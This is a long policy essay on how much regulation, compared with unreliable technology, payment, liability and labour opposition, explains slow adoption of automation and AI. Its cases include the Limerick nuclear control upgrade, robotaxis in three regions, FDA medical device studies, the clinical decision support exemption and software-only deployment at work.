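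Combining them makes a common-cause failure more serious, so Constellation is adding a diverse protection system on a different computer platform, made by Emerson. In its evaluation, the NRC assumed that a software fault had disabled every function of the main Westinghouse software and checked that the plant could still cope. Operators will also have shutdown buttons wired so that the software cannot block them.

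One weak point remained because both the main system and the backup send commands to most pumps and valves through the same type of interface module. If all the modules failed at once, operators could not use either system to control that equipment from the control room. The modules run no software, but the fixed logic on their programmable chips could still contain a design error.

Constellation argued that testing had ruled out a hidden defect, rather than proposing a second kind of module. Its evidence included a simulation of every combination of inputs to the chip's logic, completed in 2025, and a mathematical check that the tested logic matched the circuit. It made this argument in a letter dated 26 September 2025, exactly three years after it applied, and the NRC granted the amendments about three months later. The timing suggests that the modules were among the last difficult issues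 in the review, though the NRC does not say how much time they added.

Constellation sent 30 supplements. One replaced the whole application, because the public version had mistakenly included confidential information. The Limerick review took 39 months, compared with two years at Oconee, even though Limerick used a newer process designed to be quicker. Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) explained, while the NRC was developing this process, that it lets an owner get approval before it has finished testing the system. That saves time only if the design is settled enough to review.

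Even so, the review accounts for a small part of Limerick's time with analogue controls, since the first reactor had been running for 36 years when Constellation applied. In *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, a report by the Idaho National Laboratory and Constellation, Hunton, England and colleagues (2023) say that regulatory barriers had historically prevented most such upgrades. They add that although those barriers had largely gone, owners still hesitated because they saw regulatory and financial risks in going first. The US Department of Energy supported the project partly to give other owners an example to follow.

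The financial case for replacing the controls is also weaker than their age might suggest, because they still work, although they are getting more expensive to maintain. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) gives illustrative figures of $70 million to $120 million for upgrading two reactors, with direct savings of more than $4 million a year and a payback period of 12 to 15 years. Constellation (2026) puts the actual budget at $167 million. The project can still pay for itself, since the first reactor had 18 years left on its licence at the time of approval. An owner that expected to close its plant in ten years would have no financial reason to start such an upgrade.

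Waiting for a refuelling outage adds further delay. American reactors typically refuel every 18 to 24 months, so missing one outage can delay installation by up to two years. Even after approval, Constellation filed another request in July 2026, *License Amendment Request to Reinstate and Apply RICT Applications* (2026), about the risk-based limits on how long equipment may be out of service.

### Where AI fits in

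AI has entered nuclear plants mainly through office work and maintenance. In late 2024 PG&E began introducing a generative AI tool that helps staff at Diablo Canyon search the plant's technical documents. Other companies offer AI that drafts licence documents. Plant owners also use machine learning to sort the thousands of problem reports staff file each year, and to look for early signs of wear in data from pumps and motors. These tools generally need no licence amendment, because they only advise people and aren't connected to the safety systems.

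Regulators have not ruled out AI in safety functions. The NRC's 2023 AI strategy classifies systems by autonomy, from those that offer information to those that operate without human intervention. In a joint paper published in September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators also considered how much harm a failure could cause. Developers would still have to show that a system is safe without a reliable way to calculate how often it will fail.

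A neural network would make common-cause failure harder to rule out. Four copies of one network would make the same mistakes, and four different networks might still fail on the same inputs if they were trained on the same data. Exhaustive testing, which Constellation used for its interface modules, would be impossible. A computer can quickly simulate the million or so input combinations of a circuit with 20 on-off inputs, but a network that reads 100 measurements, each rounded to one of ten levels, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible combinations.

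But AI would add little to a protection system, because a simple circuit can already detect well when pressure has passed a limit. AI could save owners far more money by planning outages, diagnosing faults and helping operators, and much of that is possible while the analogue safety controls stay in place. NRC rules set a minimum number of licensed operators for each plant, however, so even if an AI system could do their work, an owner could not employ fewer than that minimum unless the agency granted an exemption or changed the rules, perhaps as part of the overhaul that a 2025 presidential order started.

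## How much of the delay is due to the rules?

A regulator's review may explain only a small part of a long delay, as at Limerick. Automation in a regulated industry can also be slow because the technology isn't reliable enough, nobody will pay for it, companies fear lawsuits or workers fight it. These explanations overlap. For example, an unreliable product takes longer to approve, and a union that opposes a machine may lobby for a rule against it. But each explanation predicts a different pattern.

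| Explanation | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Approval | Use begins soon after permission, and much earlier where the law requires none |
| Unreliable technology | Use begins late even where the law requires no permission, and early users find serious faults |
| Weak demand or payment | Approved products go unused until somebody pays for them |
| Liability | Use depends on who pays for accidents, even under the same approval rules |
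| Labour opposition | Use is slowest where workers have the power to block it |

Driverless cars are a good test because different places have applied very different rules to similar technology. Medical devices are another, because the FDA has changed the rules for some types but not others.

### Driverless cars under three sets of rules

Because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, no federal agency has to approve driving software before a company puts it on the road. An ordinary car can meet the federal standards whether a person or a computer is driving. States decide whether driverless cars may operate. Arizona and Texas long required very little, while California requires one permit to run the cars and another to charge passengers.

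In the European Union, a car needs type approval before it goes on sale. Popa (2026) reports in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software* that the only EU-wide route for a fully automated car is capped at 1,500 vehicles a year. A company can instead ask a national government for permission, which is valid only in that country. In China, cities issue permits under national direction.

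| | First driverless rides for the public | Scale in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Phoenix, October 2020 | Over 500,000 rides a week by Waymo alone |
| China | Wuhan and Chongqing, August 2022 | About 34 million autonomous km by Baidu in the third quarter, including some abroad |
| European Union | Zagreb, September 2026 | One 22 km route |

The American total comes from Alphabet's Waymo (Nusca (2026), in *What California regulators want from Waymo*). The state regulator's data show 1,528,823 Waymo rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The figure for Baidu's Apollo Go service in China comes from 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*. Waymo drove about 54 million km in California alone over the same three months. A year earlier, Baidu had reported 3.1 million driverless rides for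 the quarter, or about 240,000 a week.

Although the table seems to support the approval explanation, since the region that requires type approval came last by four years, the pattern within the United States is the reverse. California has much stricter rules than Arizona or Texas, yet it accounts for up to 70% of Waymo's rides. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates that more than 2,100 of Waymo's roughly 3,600 cars are in San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo is a Californian company and those are large, rich markets, which evidently mattered more to it than an easy permit.

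The six-year gap between Phoenix and Zagreb also overstates the effect of European rules. Germany has had a law allowing driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021, but in August 2026 Waymo was only about to start mapping and testing there, with specialists at the wheel (AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026)). The Zagreb service uses software from the Chinese company Pony.ai, which was already carrying passengers without drivers in China, but the service still ran with trained operators aboard from April until September. The cap of 1,500 vehicles a year can't have slowed a service this small, though it could soon matter to Pony.ai and its Croatian partner Verne, which want more than 2,000 cars in Europe.

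Type approval doesn't always put Europe last, either. In 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling German customers a system that lets the driver look away from the road in slow motorway traffic. American customers got it more than a year later. An international regulation had already specified what such a system must do. Few customers bought it, and in early 2026 Mercedes left it out of the updated S-Class.

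### Why Austin waited ten years

Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009. In October 2015 it let a blind man, Steve Mahan, ride alone through Austin in a car with no steering wheel. Texas required no permit for the trip, and in 2017 the state barred cities from adding their own rules. Waymo still did not open its driverless service to the public in Austin until March 2025. Tesla, whose chief executive had predicted a million robotaxis by 2020, started its own Austin service in June 2025 with an employee in each car to monitor it.

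The most likely reason for the wait is that even a thousand successful trips are very little evidence of safety. American roads have about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule used for medical tests, a company would have to drive about 270 million miles without a death to be 95% confident of matching that rate or doing better. Waymo's total mileage passed 270 million only in 2026. Less serious crashes are much more common, so a company can learn sooner whether its cars have fewer of them. Waymo calculates that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers.

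A company also can't collect those miles all at once. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a loop in which better software let cars drive in harder conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the software. A game-playing program can run through a similar loop in hours, but each round with cars puts people at risk, so developers could expand the driving only gradually. By their account, the process would have taken many years under any set of rules.

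New faults are still turning up. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a closed construction site and one had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, but its corrections did not solve the problem. The cars also still depend partly on people. In the third quarter, remote staff stepped in about four times per 100 rides in California.

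Money was another constraint. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Waymo's cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove in California. A company with such losses has a reason to expand carefully, even in cities that would welcome it.

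One objection is that Texas and Arizona were never free of regulation, because officials could stop a service after an accident. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors gave up on the business the following year. In Wuhan, more than 100 Baidu cars stopped at once on 31 March 2026, leaving some passengers stuck for up to 90 minutes (Spooky (2026), in *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). The Chinese authorities then suspended robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. The prospect of a shutdown probably made companies slower to remove the human driver, but only because they thought a serious failure was reasonably likely. Their caution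 therefore came from the state of the technology as well as from the law.

### How much the rules did delay driverless cars

Waymo began giving employees driverless rides in San Francisco in March 2022, and California allowed it to charge the public for them in August 2023. The certification lag was therefore at most 17 months, or about a tenth of the time since the project began. More recently, the state has approved territory faster than Waymo can expand into it. California approved service across 18 counties in August 2026, and Waymo was still extending its coverage in October, when it added nearly 250 square miles in five areas, two of them outside the state (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

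Restrictions on an existing service have had a modest effect too. Waymo averaged about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August, when its cars were mostly off the freeways, and 357,000 in September. Even if the freeway pause caused the whole difference, it reduced Waymo's rides by about a fifth.

The rules have done more to delay unusual vehicles. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, builds a car without manual controls, which cannot meet federal standards written for human drivers. It has permission to demonstrate the car but not to charge for rides. Zoox applied for an exemption in September 2025 and had no decision by the middle of 2026, according to the law firm Covington (2026). The US road safety regulator has proposed dropping several requirements that make no sense without a driver, such as a standard for windscreen wipers. Here the need for approval explains the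 delay well, because a very similar service in an ordinary car doesn't need the exemption.

Liability seems to have mattered less. Waymo operates its own cars and knows it will be held responsible for their crashes, so it didn't need to wait for courts to divide the blame between a maker and a driver. Labour unions have opposed driverless vehicles, including the exemption for Zoox, with mixed results. California's legislature passed a bill in 2023 to require a person in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed it. Opposition could grow as driverless vehicles affect jobs more. Tidmarsh (2026) reports data in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* showing that Los Angeles ride-hailing drivers have worked and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, though other factors may have contributed.

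### What happened when device rules differed

Studies of medical devices come closer to isolating the effect of approval. The best three all concern the same regulator, though none is about AI.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), by the economist Ariel Dora Stern, compares how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk medical device of each type with how long it took to approve later ones. The first device took 7.2 months (34%) longer, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing such a device to market. Small firms were less likely to introduce the first device of a type.

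Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the difference, but that reviews became noticeably shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from not knowing what the regulator wants, rather than from new kinds of device being harder to assess. Companies with generative AI products face the same uncertainty today, although Stern's seven months may not carry over to them, since the devices she studied went through the FDA's most demanding route.

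*Regulating the Innovators* (Parker Rogers, 2022) studies what happens when the FDA moves a type of device into a lower risk class. The change can save a company a lot of money. In an industry-backed survey from 2010, makers put the average cost of developing a device and bringing it to market at $94 million under premarket approval and $31 million under a 510(k). Rogers compared the types that moved with similar types that did not, before and after each change. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opened afterwards was the effect of lighter regulation.

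The device types under lighter regulation gained more new products, patents and firms, and the procedures that used them had lower prices. Rogers found no measurable rise in serious injuries or deaths from defective devices, and in some groups the rate fell. A possible reason is that makers have to worry more about liability when a device moves down a class. American law shields devices with premarket approval from many lawsuits, and a device that moves down loses this protection.

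These results are striking, but they apply to devices the FDA had already judged safe enough to regulate less strictly. Deregulating the riskiest devices could have very different effects. Some of the new products may also have come from firms that would otherwise have developed other types of device, which would make the overall gain for medicine smaller.

Matthew Grennan and Robert Town reached a more favourable view of regulation in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (2020). They studied coronary stents, the mesh tubes that hold arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. The EU then required much less clinical evidence than the FDA before a stent could be sold, so European doctors got new models earlier and had more choice, but had to learn more about each stent's quality by using it. Grennan and Town fitted a model of how doctors choose and learn to hospital data, then used it to calculate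 how patients and makers would fare with more or less testing before sale. They found that American requirements were close to the best level and that Europe would have gained from requiring more testing.

Together, the three studies suggest that approval slows innovation substantially, but that much of the delay brings some benefit. The delay caused by the uncertainty Stern measured brings the least benefit. The optimum for stents may not hold for AI software, because a maker can withdraw or correct a program overnight, while a surgeon can't easily remove a stent.

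### Cleared tools that doctors rarely used

Insurance claims suggest that doctors rarely use most medical AI tools even after the FDA clears them, so approval is probably not the main obstacle. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for the billing codes created specifically for medical AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses had passed 10,000 claims: assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease.

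The AI eye tests generated about 15,000 insurance claims in five years in the United States, where some 38 million people have diabetes and doctors recommend that they have regular eye exams. Fear of liability does not obviously explain the low number, since the maker of IDx-DR, the first such system, accepts responsibility for its diagnoses. But claims leave out much of the use of medical AI, because most AI tools have no billing code and a hospital that pays for one out of its own budget files no claim.

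Newer surveys show wider use. In a 2024 government survey, 71% of American hospitals reported using predictive AI built into their record systems, up from 66% a year earlier, though the FDA never reviewed much of that software. In a European Society of Radiology survey the same year, 48% of respondents used AI in their work, compared with 20% in 2018. Only 572 members responded, and AI enthusiasts were probably overrepresented.

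A medical tool can spread through most of the United States within a decade of approval if somebody pays for it, even if it doesn't help. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and a few years later Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying extra for its use. By 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. A study of more than 625,000 mammograms later found that it had not improved their accuracy.

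### Why radiologists kept their jobs

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would soon read scans better. In 2025 American programmes offered a record of about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, and many employers had trouble filling posts.

In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images and the rest on other work, such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI halved the reading time, it would save 18% of their hours, which growth in the number of scans can absorb in a few years. The cleared tools are also so narrow that a radiologist still has to check the image for anything the tool doesn't cover.

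The rules are partly responsible for the delay. The FDA has cleared most tools as aids to a radiologist, and US federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram. How much these rules limit the labour AI can save depends on how a country organises the work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial of more than 100,000 women there used AI to decide which images needed only one reader, which cut the reading work by 44% without missing more cancers. American clinics usually have only one reader, so the same software would save them far less work unless the law allowed it to read some images alone. Low use of cleared AI is therefore good evidence that narrow tools have limited value, but weaker evidence about what AI could do under different rules.

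### A tool that needed more testing

Faster deployment isn't always better. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, offered a sepsis tool as part of its software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review. The tool missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment saves lives.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the sepsis tool on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The tool missed 67% of these cases despite raising an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had failed to treat promptly.

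Epic had reported much better results from its own tests. A common measure of such a tool is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it, which would be 50% for guessing. Epic's tests put this chance at 76% to 83%, while the Michigan researchers found 63%. Epic later redesigned the tool.

An FDA review might not have caught the problem if it had relied on the same data that made the tool look good. An independent test on patients from another hospital exposed it, using only stored records. Waiting for such a test would have delayed the tool by months rather than years and would have spared doctors thousands of false alarms. In April 2024 the FDA authorised a different AI sepsis test through the De Novo route, so review didn't permanently keep this kind of product off the market.

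### What removing the rules would change

The estimates below assume that regulators grant permission on the day a company asks for it, while payment, liability and everything else stay the same. They are judgements from the evidence so far, not the output of a model, and cover only the time to first use.

| Use | Time saved | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in the United States | 0 to 2 years per city | Reliability and the cost of a fleet |
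| Robotaxis in Europe | 2 to 4 years | Local testing and few suppliers |
| Narrow medical AI | 6 to 12 months | Payment and limited usefulness |
| General medical AI | 2 to 6 years | Unproven reliability and liability |
| One pilot alone during an airliner's cruise | 5 to 10 years, once the equipment exists | No proven substitute for the second pilot |
| Digital safety controls in old reactors | 3 to 10 years | Small savings and long gaps between outages |

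For aircraft, slow fleet replacement would still account for most of the wait before a new system became common. For nuclear plants, the upper figure includes the effect of owners never applying because they expected a long review. Even so, many owners would keep their analogue controls, which still work.

General medical AI is the hardest case to judge and probably the one where the rules matter most. The upper figure assumes that companies will wait for final FDA guidance, which would come in about 2032 if the agency repeats its earlier pace. The lower figure assumes that some will apply sooner, as UpDoc did. A general model could run on computers that hospitals already own, so little besides the need for approval would keep it from reaching most hospitals quickly. But without a review, the first large test of its reliability would be on patients.

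## How far can frontier AI spread through software alone?

Law firms, software companies and advertising agencies already own the computers they need to use AI, as hospitals do, but unlike hospitals they need no regulator's permission to install it. Such software-only deployment, the use of AI on existing computers and networks with no new certified machine, avoids both certification and capital replacement. A company in a regulated industry can avoid them in other ways. It can restrict AI to advisory use, in which the AI recommends and a responsible human decides. Or it can automate the machines it already has by downloading software to them, fitting a kit or putting a robot at the controls.

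### How much work needs no certified machine

*How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020) gives a first estimate of how far AI could spread through software alone. It ruled out occupations whose workers, for example, mostly work outdoors or operate vehicles, and found that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home. These jobs paid 46% of all wages. Since pay makes up roughly half of American national income, the wages for this work come to about a quarter of national income. Including the profits that firms earn from the same work would raise the share.

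Remote work isn't quite the same as work that software could do. Dingel and Neiman count nearly all teaching as possible from home, although many pupils learned less from remote lessons, and their figure leaves out the paperwork in jobs done in person. Some desk work also needs a licensed human. An AI system might draw up the plans for a bridge, but this would be advisory use because an engineer has to sign them.

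Newer estimates start from tasks instead of whole jobs. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven language models rate 18,796 tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of what workers do. A task scored 1 if a general AI agent, using only a browser, office software and the worker's own logins, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. It scored 0.5 if the agent would also need extra software, deeper access to the company's systems or the ability to interpret images, and 0 otherwise. They adjusted the scores to fit recorded use of Anthropic's Claude and weighted each task by an estimate of the time workers spend on it. On this measure, 23% of American workers, or 30 million people, are in occupations that score above 0.5. Without the adjustment for Claude use, the share would be 30%.

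The result depends heavily on the half point. The number falls to 8.6 million workers, about 7%, if only direct exposure counts, and rises to 45 million, about 34%, if tasks that need extra software or image analysis get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit to give software that hasn't been built. The lower figure is closer to what workers can do with a chatbot today, and the higher one to what AI could reach once companies connect it to their own systems. Connecting it takes a lot of work but rarely requires a regulator's permission.

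Weighting tasks by the time they take greatly changes some jobs' estimated exposure to AI. By an influential earlier method, 44% of a massage therapist's tasks are exposed, including planning treatments, keeping records and referring clients elsewhere. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of the therapist's hours. They took the frequency of each task from government surveys, had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer to do once, and then solved for durations that add up to a normal working day. Weighting by time lowered exposure for most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones, and it shifted the top of the exposure ranking from clerical jobs towards analytical ones.

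A reasonable central guess is that software alone could eventually reach about a third of the American economy, measured by pay, though the share could be as little as a fifth or as much as a half. Well-paid work is more exposed. In Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index, average exposure is 0.42 for the highest-paid fifth of workers and 0.09 for the lowest-paid fifth.

These scores are judgements about what AI could do. *Remote Labor Index* (2025) tests AI agents more directly, on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. An agent gets credit for a project only if its work is good enough for a paying client to accept. The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November,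 according to Anthropic figures reported in Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026).

Even a perfect score would not mean AI could do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. A freelancer gets a written brief and the necessary files, while an employee often has to find out what the boss wants, who has the data and why the last attempt failed.

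### How much AI people use at work

| Measure for the United States | Share |
|---|---|
| Jobs that people could do entirely from home, 2020 | 37% |
| Workers in occupations with AI exposure above 0.5, 2026 | 23% (7% to 34%) |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week, second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| Working hours in which they used it | 6.3% |
| Working hours it saved, by their own estimate | 2.2% |

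The last three figures come from a quarterly survey of workers aged 18 to 64, reported in the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. Other surveys find less use. In a two-year study involving the polling company Gallup, 28% of employees used AI at least weekly, according to Chalfant (2026) in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*. Use is still growing. The share of hours saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2% in the year to early 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*.

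The economists who run the quarterly survey call this adoption "widespread but shallow". Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, then asked which they did and which they used AI for. Two in five tasks had adoption rates above 20%, but none exceeded 70%. People who do nearly the same work therefore vary widely in whether they use AI for it.

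Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in adoption between occupations, depending on whose scores Bick and colleagues used. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores predicted, perhaps because of privacy rules or modest technical skills. Workers with a lot of freedom in how they do their jobs used it more. People who had learned to use AI for one task tended to extend it to others, so they may use it more as they gain experience.

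The effect on productivity is still small. If workers spent all the time they saved on equally useful work, output would rise by a little over 2%. Executives report a much smaller gain. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over three years. In a revised version of the paper, summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, executives estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth, raising productivity by about 0.6% in total. They expected it to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

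Other estimates are higher. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) puts the productivity gain at American firms at about 0.6% in 2025 alone, based on the changes in revenue and employment that 734 financial executives attributed to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that productivity had grown by 1.9% more than expected in total since late 2022, according to Fortune, but this extra growth could have causes other than AI.

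The survey by Baslandze and colleagues also gives direct evidence that software-only deployment avoids slow capital turnover. Running costs such as subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at small firms and 54% at large ones. The typical firm bought little new equipment. A small firm expected to spend only $12,500 on AI in 2026, and it can cancel a subscription far more easily than sell a machine.

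Certification and capital replacement do not slow AI that spreads through software alone, so they cannot explain why it had saved only about 2% of working hours by mid-2026. Executives who had not invested in AI blamed untrained staff, immature technology and worries about privacy. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that obstacles like these slow adoption. But nearly all the survey evidence predates Fable 5.2, and a worker who gave up on AI in 2025 because it could not finish a project might find in 2027 that it can.

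### The exemption for advice to doctors

Advisory use extends AI into regulated industries. Nuclear plants, for example, already use AI to search technical documents. The legal boundary is clearest in American medicine, where Congress decided in December 2016 that some software for doctors is not a medical device at all, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. To qualify for the exemption, software must meet all four of these criteria:

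1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system, such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives a health professional support or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
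4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) quotes the first criterion, and the law firm Hooper Lundy quotes the end of the fourth. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* sums up the rest as requiring ordinary clinical information, options instead of commands, and clear reasoning.

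On 6 January 2026 the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria, with the biggest changes to the third. Under the 2022 guidance, software counted as a device if it gave a doctor one answer instead of a list. Now the agency "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, according to the FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. The software is still legally a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against its maker. The agency also stopped listing urgent decisions as a reason to fail the third criterion, according to the National Law Review.

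This suits language models, since a doctor who asks one a question usually wants a single answer rather than a list of options. It also leaves developers some uncertainty. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that developers must judge for themselves when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. Enforcement discretion is also a policy that a later administration could withdraw without going to Congress.

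The fourth criterion is awkward for language models. A model can write out its reasons, but researchers have found that these do not always match how it reached its answer. This mismatch may not matter legally if the doctor can check the recommendation by other means. If a model cites a guideline when recommending a drug, for example, the doctor can read the guideline to see whether it supports the choice. Checking is harder when the model draws on dozens of weak clues that nobody could review in a ten-minute appointment.

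### One model on both sides of the line

Whether the FDA regulates a frontier model used in a hospital depends on what the supplier intends the model to do.

| Intended use | Status | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| List possible diagnoses, with reasons, from the text of the patient's record | Exempt | A doctor can review the basis and choose |
| Suggest a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | The FDA may choose not to enforce the device rules | The model reads text, not the scan |
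| Find the abnormality on the scan itself | Regulated | Analysing an image fails the first criterion |
| Warn that a heart attack is imminent | Regulated | The FDA treats predicting imminent events as a device function |
| Tell the patient whether to go to hospital | Not exempt | The user is not a health professional |
| Order the treatment itself | Regulated | The model replaces the doctor's decision |

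The example of the radiologist's findings comes from Covington. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* distinguishes long-term from imminent risk. Software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device.

The line therefore depends little on what the model can do. Many frontier models accept images as readily as text, so a hospital that wants to stay within the exemption may have to block a feature it has paid for. The rule also gives developers a reason to put a human between the image and the model. A radiologist reads the scan and types up the findings, and the model works only from that text, which omits anything the radiologist missed.

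### How many doctors and patients already ask chatbots

Doctors took up AI quickly when it needed no approval. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, 66% of doctors said they used some kind of AI in their practice, up from 38% a year earlier, though much of this use was for paperwork. In a British survey of about 1,000 general practitioners the same year, 20% used generative AI in their clinical work, and more than a quarter of those used it to suggest possible diagnoses. OpenEvidence, an American chatbot that answers doctors' questions from medical journals, said verified health professionals had consulted it about 18 million times in December 2025. The company offers it free to doctors and earns money from advertising, so it avoids the long wait for insurers to pay that held back so many cleared devices.

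Patients are a much larger group. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. The exemption for advice to doctors does not cover this use, because no health professional is involved. General chatbots instead avoid device regulation because their makers say they do not intend them for diagnosis or treatment, although tens of millions of people use them for something close to that. The FDA's concern about how to approve a general medical chatbot therefore applies to products that openly claim to practise medicine, while patients already have similar models on their phones.

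Patients may not get the full benefit of chatbots even when many people use them. Researchers at the University of Oxford gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Chatbot users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it.

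### What human approval costs

Requiring a human to approve every decision limits the speed of the work. Suppose a doctor takes ten minutes to answer a patient's message. If AI drafts the answer instantly but the doctor needs three minutes to check it, the doctor can answer at most 3.3 times as many messages, however good the drafts become. An AI system that sent its own answers could handle thousands at once, including at night. When checking takes as long as doing the work, as with reading a scan carefully, using AI only as an adviser saves almost no time.

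Approval can also make the decisions worse. Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, and a doctor catches half of its errors but wrongly overrules it in 1% of the cases where it was right. The combined error rate is about 1.5%, higher than the AI's alone. The doctor helps only if they catch more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as AI improves.

In a 2024 experiment, 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors with access gained little of its advantage. A review of 106 experiments in many fields found that humans and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. These results don't justify removing the doctor, because written cases are easier for AI than real patients,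 who forget things and speak unclearly, but they do show that adding a human is not automatically a safeguard.

The opposite problem is that approval becomes a formality. In a German experiment, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but only about 20% when it was wrong. Even among very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

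Pressure to save time makes this worse. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, through a system that let them sign off in batches. Cigna disputed the account. A hospital that judged its staff by how many AI drafts they approved in an hour could end up with an AI system that acts alone in practice, even though no regulator had assessed it for that.

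Without a test of whether reviewers are still paying attention, a signature is weak evidence that a human checked anything. Employers could run such tests. Airport scanners occasionally project a fake weapon into the image of a bag to test the screener. A hospital could similarly put known errors in some of its AI drafts and retrain reviewers who miss too many.

### Updating machines already in service

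A software update can change a whole fleet within weeks. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because their driver-assistance system did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it delivered the remedy as an over-the-air software update. Replacing the cars, or even bringing them to a workshop, would have taken far longer.

Whether an update also avoids certification depends on the country and the industry. Tesla could send its city driving software to American customers without prior approval, but at the end of 2025 European owners of the same cars were still waiting for a regulator to approve it. In Europe and many other markets, a United Nations regulation requires carmakers to check whether each update affects anything covered by the car's type approval and, if it does, to get the approval extended. Updates that add an important new ability to aircraft,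 medical devices or nuclear safety systems generally need a new review.

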